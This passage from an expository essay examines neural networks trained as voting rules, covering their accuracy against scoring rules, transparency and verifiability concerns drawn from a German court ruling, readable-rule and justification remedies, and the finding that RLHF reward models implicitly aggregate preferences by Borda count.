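| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Plurality | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

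The lead over Borda is large, but Borda is the wrong rule to compare against, because theorists already knew the best rule for this aim. It is a scoring rule that gives each place points equal to the average utility voters get from the candidate they rank there. With three candidates and all divisions of utility equally likely, these averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, so the rule gives 11, 5 and 2 points. This is equivalent to 1, 1/3 and 0, compared with 1, 1/2 and 0 for Borda, and voters can count it just as easily.

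The networks found the best candidate slightly more often than this rule did, by three or four points. Anil and Bao explain that the rule maximises average total utility, not the chance of finding the best candidate, so it may accept a few more near misses in return for fewer bad choices. No rule that uses only the rankings can achieve higher total utility on average, so the networks' lead is no reason to prefer them if total utility is the aim.

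A second aim is to maximize total utility minus a penalty for inequality, and nobody has proved which rule does this best. Under the three assumptions, the best networks scored 0.66, 0.68 and 0.57, while Borda, the best of the four familiar rules, scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.53. A network may therefore be useful for this aim. However, Anil and Bao didn't compare the networks with a scoring rule whose points were tuned to it, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement requires an opaque rule.

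Real ballots don't reveal utilities, so every rule of this kind depends on an assumption about voters' utilities. If the designers of a scoring rule assume that voters have strong favourites, they give first place relatively more points, which anyone can see and object to. In a network, the same assumption affects thousands or millions of weights but isn't plainly visible in any of them.

### What voters lose

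Under Borda, a voter who moves A up one place gives A one more point and takes one from the candidate A passes, which can never hurt A. Unless a trained network is designed to guarantee the same, the voter can't rule out that ranking A higher will hurt A.

A network that is highly accurate on average can still pick the wrong winner in an important election. People also make mistakes when they count paper ballots, but a recount can correct them. Running the network again on the same ballots would produce the same wrong winner. Formal checking can rule out some errors in advance, but so far it is practical only for small networks.

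Whoever chooses the network also gains power over the results. Two networks that are each 99% accurate can disagree on up to 2% of elections, even if their training differed only in the random starting weights. An official who trains 100 networks and picks one could influence a close result without breaking any written rule. An and Du's list of the field's open problems includes the related question of who chooses the axioms and the weights in the loss, and how other people can contest that choice. A parliament can't usefully debate half a million network weights the way it can debate whether second place should earn one point or two.

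### The right to check the count

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) considered a similar problem with simpler machines, computers that stored votes only electronically and were used at some polling stations in the 2005 parliamentary election. The court held that elections must be public, and that each citizen must be able to verify the central steps "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". The machines did not allow this, so the court ruled their use unconstitutional.

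The court ruled the use of the machines unconstitutional even though there was no sign that they had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them, and it let the election result stand. According to its press release, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), official tests of the machines cannot replace checks by citizens, and a printout of the totals does not show whether the totals are right. Neither a faster result nor fewer counting mistakes justifies giving up public checks. Voting machines could still be constitutional if, for example, they also record each vote in another form that voters can examine.

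The judgment concerns machines that record and add up votes and doesn't discuss neural networks, but its reasoning would still be a serious obstacle to using one in a German election. Paper ballots would let citizens check what goes into the network, but not how it gets from the ballots to the winner. If the government published the weights, anyone with a computer could repeat the calculation and detect whether an official had announced a different winner. But citizens without technical knowledge would still have to rely on experts, who might be unable to explain the result themselves.

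The same objection applies to Kemeny with many candidates, since few citizens could confirm that no better ranking exists. But they could at least understand what makes a ranking best under the rule. The objection has less force when a group of friends picks a film or a website merges search results, because people can easily ignore a bad choice.

### Learning only readable rules

One remedy is to train a readable rule instead of a network. A scoring rule for m candidates has only m − 1 numbers to learn, because last place can always earn 0, and the result can be published in one line. An and Du describe the same approach for auctions, where simple templates may sacrifice some revenue or welfare but suit settings that require interpretability.

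No scoring rule satisfies the Condorcet principle. A slightly larger family of rules would avoid this problem. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum, over all her rivals, of h(v), where v is the share of voters who prefer her to that rival. If h(v) = v, this is Borda. If h(v) is 1 when v exceeds one half, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, it is the version of Copeland that counts a tie as half a win. Training could fit any increasing h between these two, and voters could see it as a single curve on a graph.

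Researchers can use a network as a benchmark for readable rules. There is no reason to accept the network's opacity if it does no better than the best readable rule on the stated aim. If it does much better, the family of readable rules probably lacks something important, and researchers know how much there is to gain.

### Justifying one result at a time

Another approach is to keep the rule and explain each result. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) gives an example with three voters, two of whom rank A, B, C while the third ranks C, B, A. If one of the first two voters were alone, A should clearly win. The remaining two voters have opposite rankings, so all three candidates should tie. Adding these two voters to the first gives no reason to change the first voter's choice, so A should win. Each step applies an axiom to a specific election, and nobody has to understand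 the axiom in general.

*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) presents an algorithm that searches for such arguments. In the paper's model, a justification has a normative part, the axioms, and an explanatory part, which shows that the axioms lead to this winner.

The length of these arguments matters if voters are to read them. Peters and colleagues proved that, for almost every large election, a number of steps quadratic in the number of candidates is about the best possible for Borda with their axioms. The number of voters doesn't affect it. Their explanation of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than one for an election with eight voters. But 300 candidates form 44,850 pairs, and they consider the method impractical for a system that distributes donated food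 among hundreds of charities.

Such arguments could accompany a network's result, but they would not make the network trustworthy. The axioms that Peters and colleagues use for Borda justify only the Borda winner, so they support the network's choice only when it is also the Borda winner, which is easier to compute directly. Weaker axioms may allow several winners without justifying the choice of any one of them.

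If officials can choose the axioms after the election, they can often justify more than one winner. In the five-voter election used earlier, the Condorcet principle justifies A in one step, and the axioms for Borda justify B. Officials could therefore give a convincing argument for either winner, even if the network that chose it followed no principle. Peters and colleagues avoid this by committing to the axioms in advance and then showing that the result satisfies them.

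In experiments with more than 600 participants, *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022) found that explanations affected both satisfaction with the result and acceptance of it. Greater acceptance is welcome if the winner is right, but it makes a wrong winner harder to challenge. Explanations can also compromise privacy, because the methods that *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) reviews reveal all the ballots. With many candidates, a voter could then sell her vote and prove how she voted by ranking the lower places in an unusual order agreed with the buyer.

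### Letting the network suggest a rule

Hornischer and Terzopoulou propose that the rules their networks found by optimising axioms could be a starting point for analysis. Researchers would study what a network does, write down a rule that captures its advantage, and prove which axioms that rule satisfies. Voters would then use the written rule instead of the network.

This solves most of the problem with imperfect extraction. A written rule that matches the network on only 95% of elections is a poor description of the network, but it may still be an excellent voting rule. Once people adopt it, it should be judged by its own properties, and its differences from the network in the other 5% of elections are not errors. However, a network's advantage may be impossible to capture in a rule short enough to read. An and Du list the reliable extraction of readable descriptions as another open problem.

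### An unannounced Borda count

Some systems already combine people's preferences by a rule that nobody announced. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. They usually fit a reward model, which gives each response a a score u(a) and predicts that people prefer a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count. The best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the response that wins most often on average gets the highest score.

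*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. As in the earlier five-voter election, three people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Red wins under Borda by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks blue first. The fitted model would predict that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three supporters of blue pretended to like red least, blue would win.

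The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model limited to weighted sums of fixed features cannot implement Borda. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such a model can violate the Pareto principle, which Borda never does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the training satisfies the Condorcet principle if a single person judges each comparison.

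In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics behind the theorem to work done long before language models. They stress that the result also depends on which responses people compare. If the developers add a near-copy of blue that everyone ranks just below the original, blue beats red by 11 points to 9, though nobody has changed their mind about the colours. Many developers also replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the rule into Copeland, under which blue wins even without the copy.
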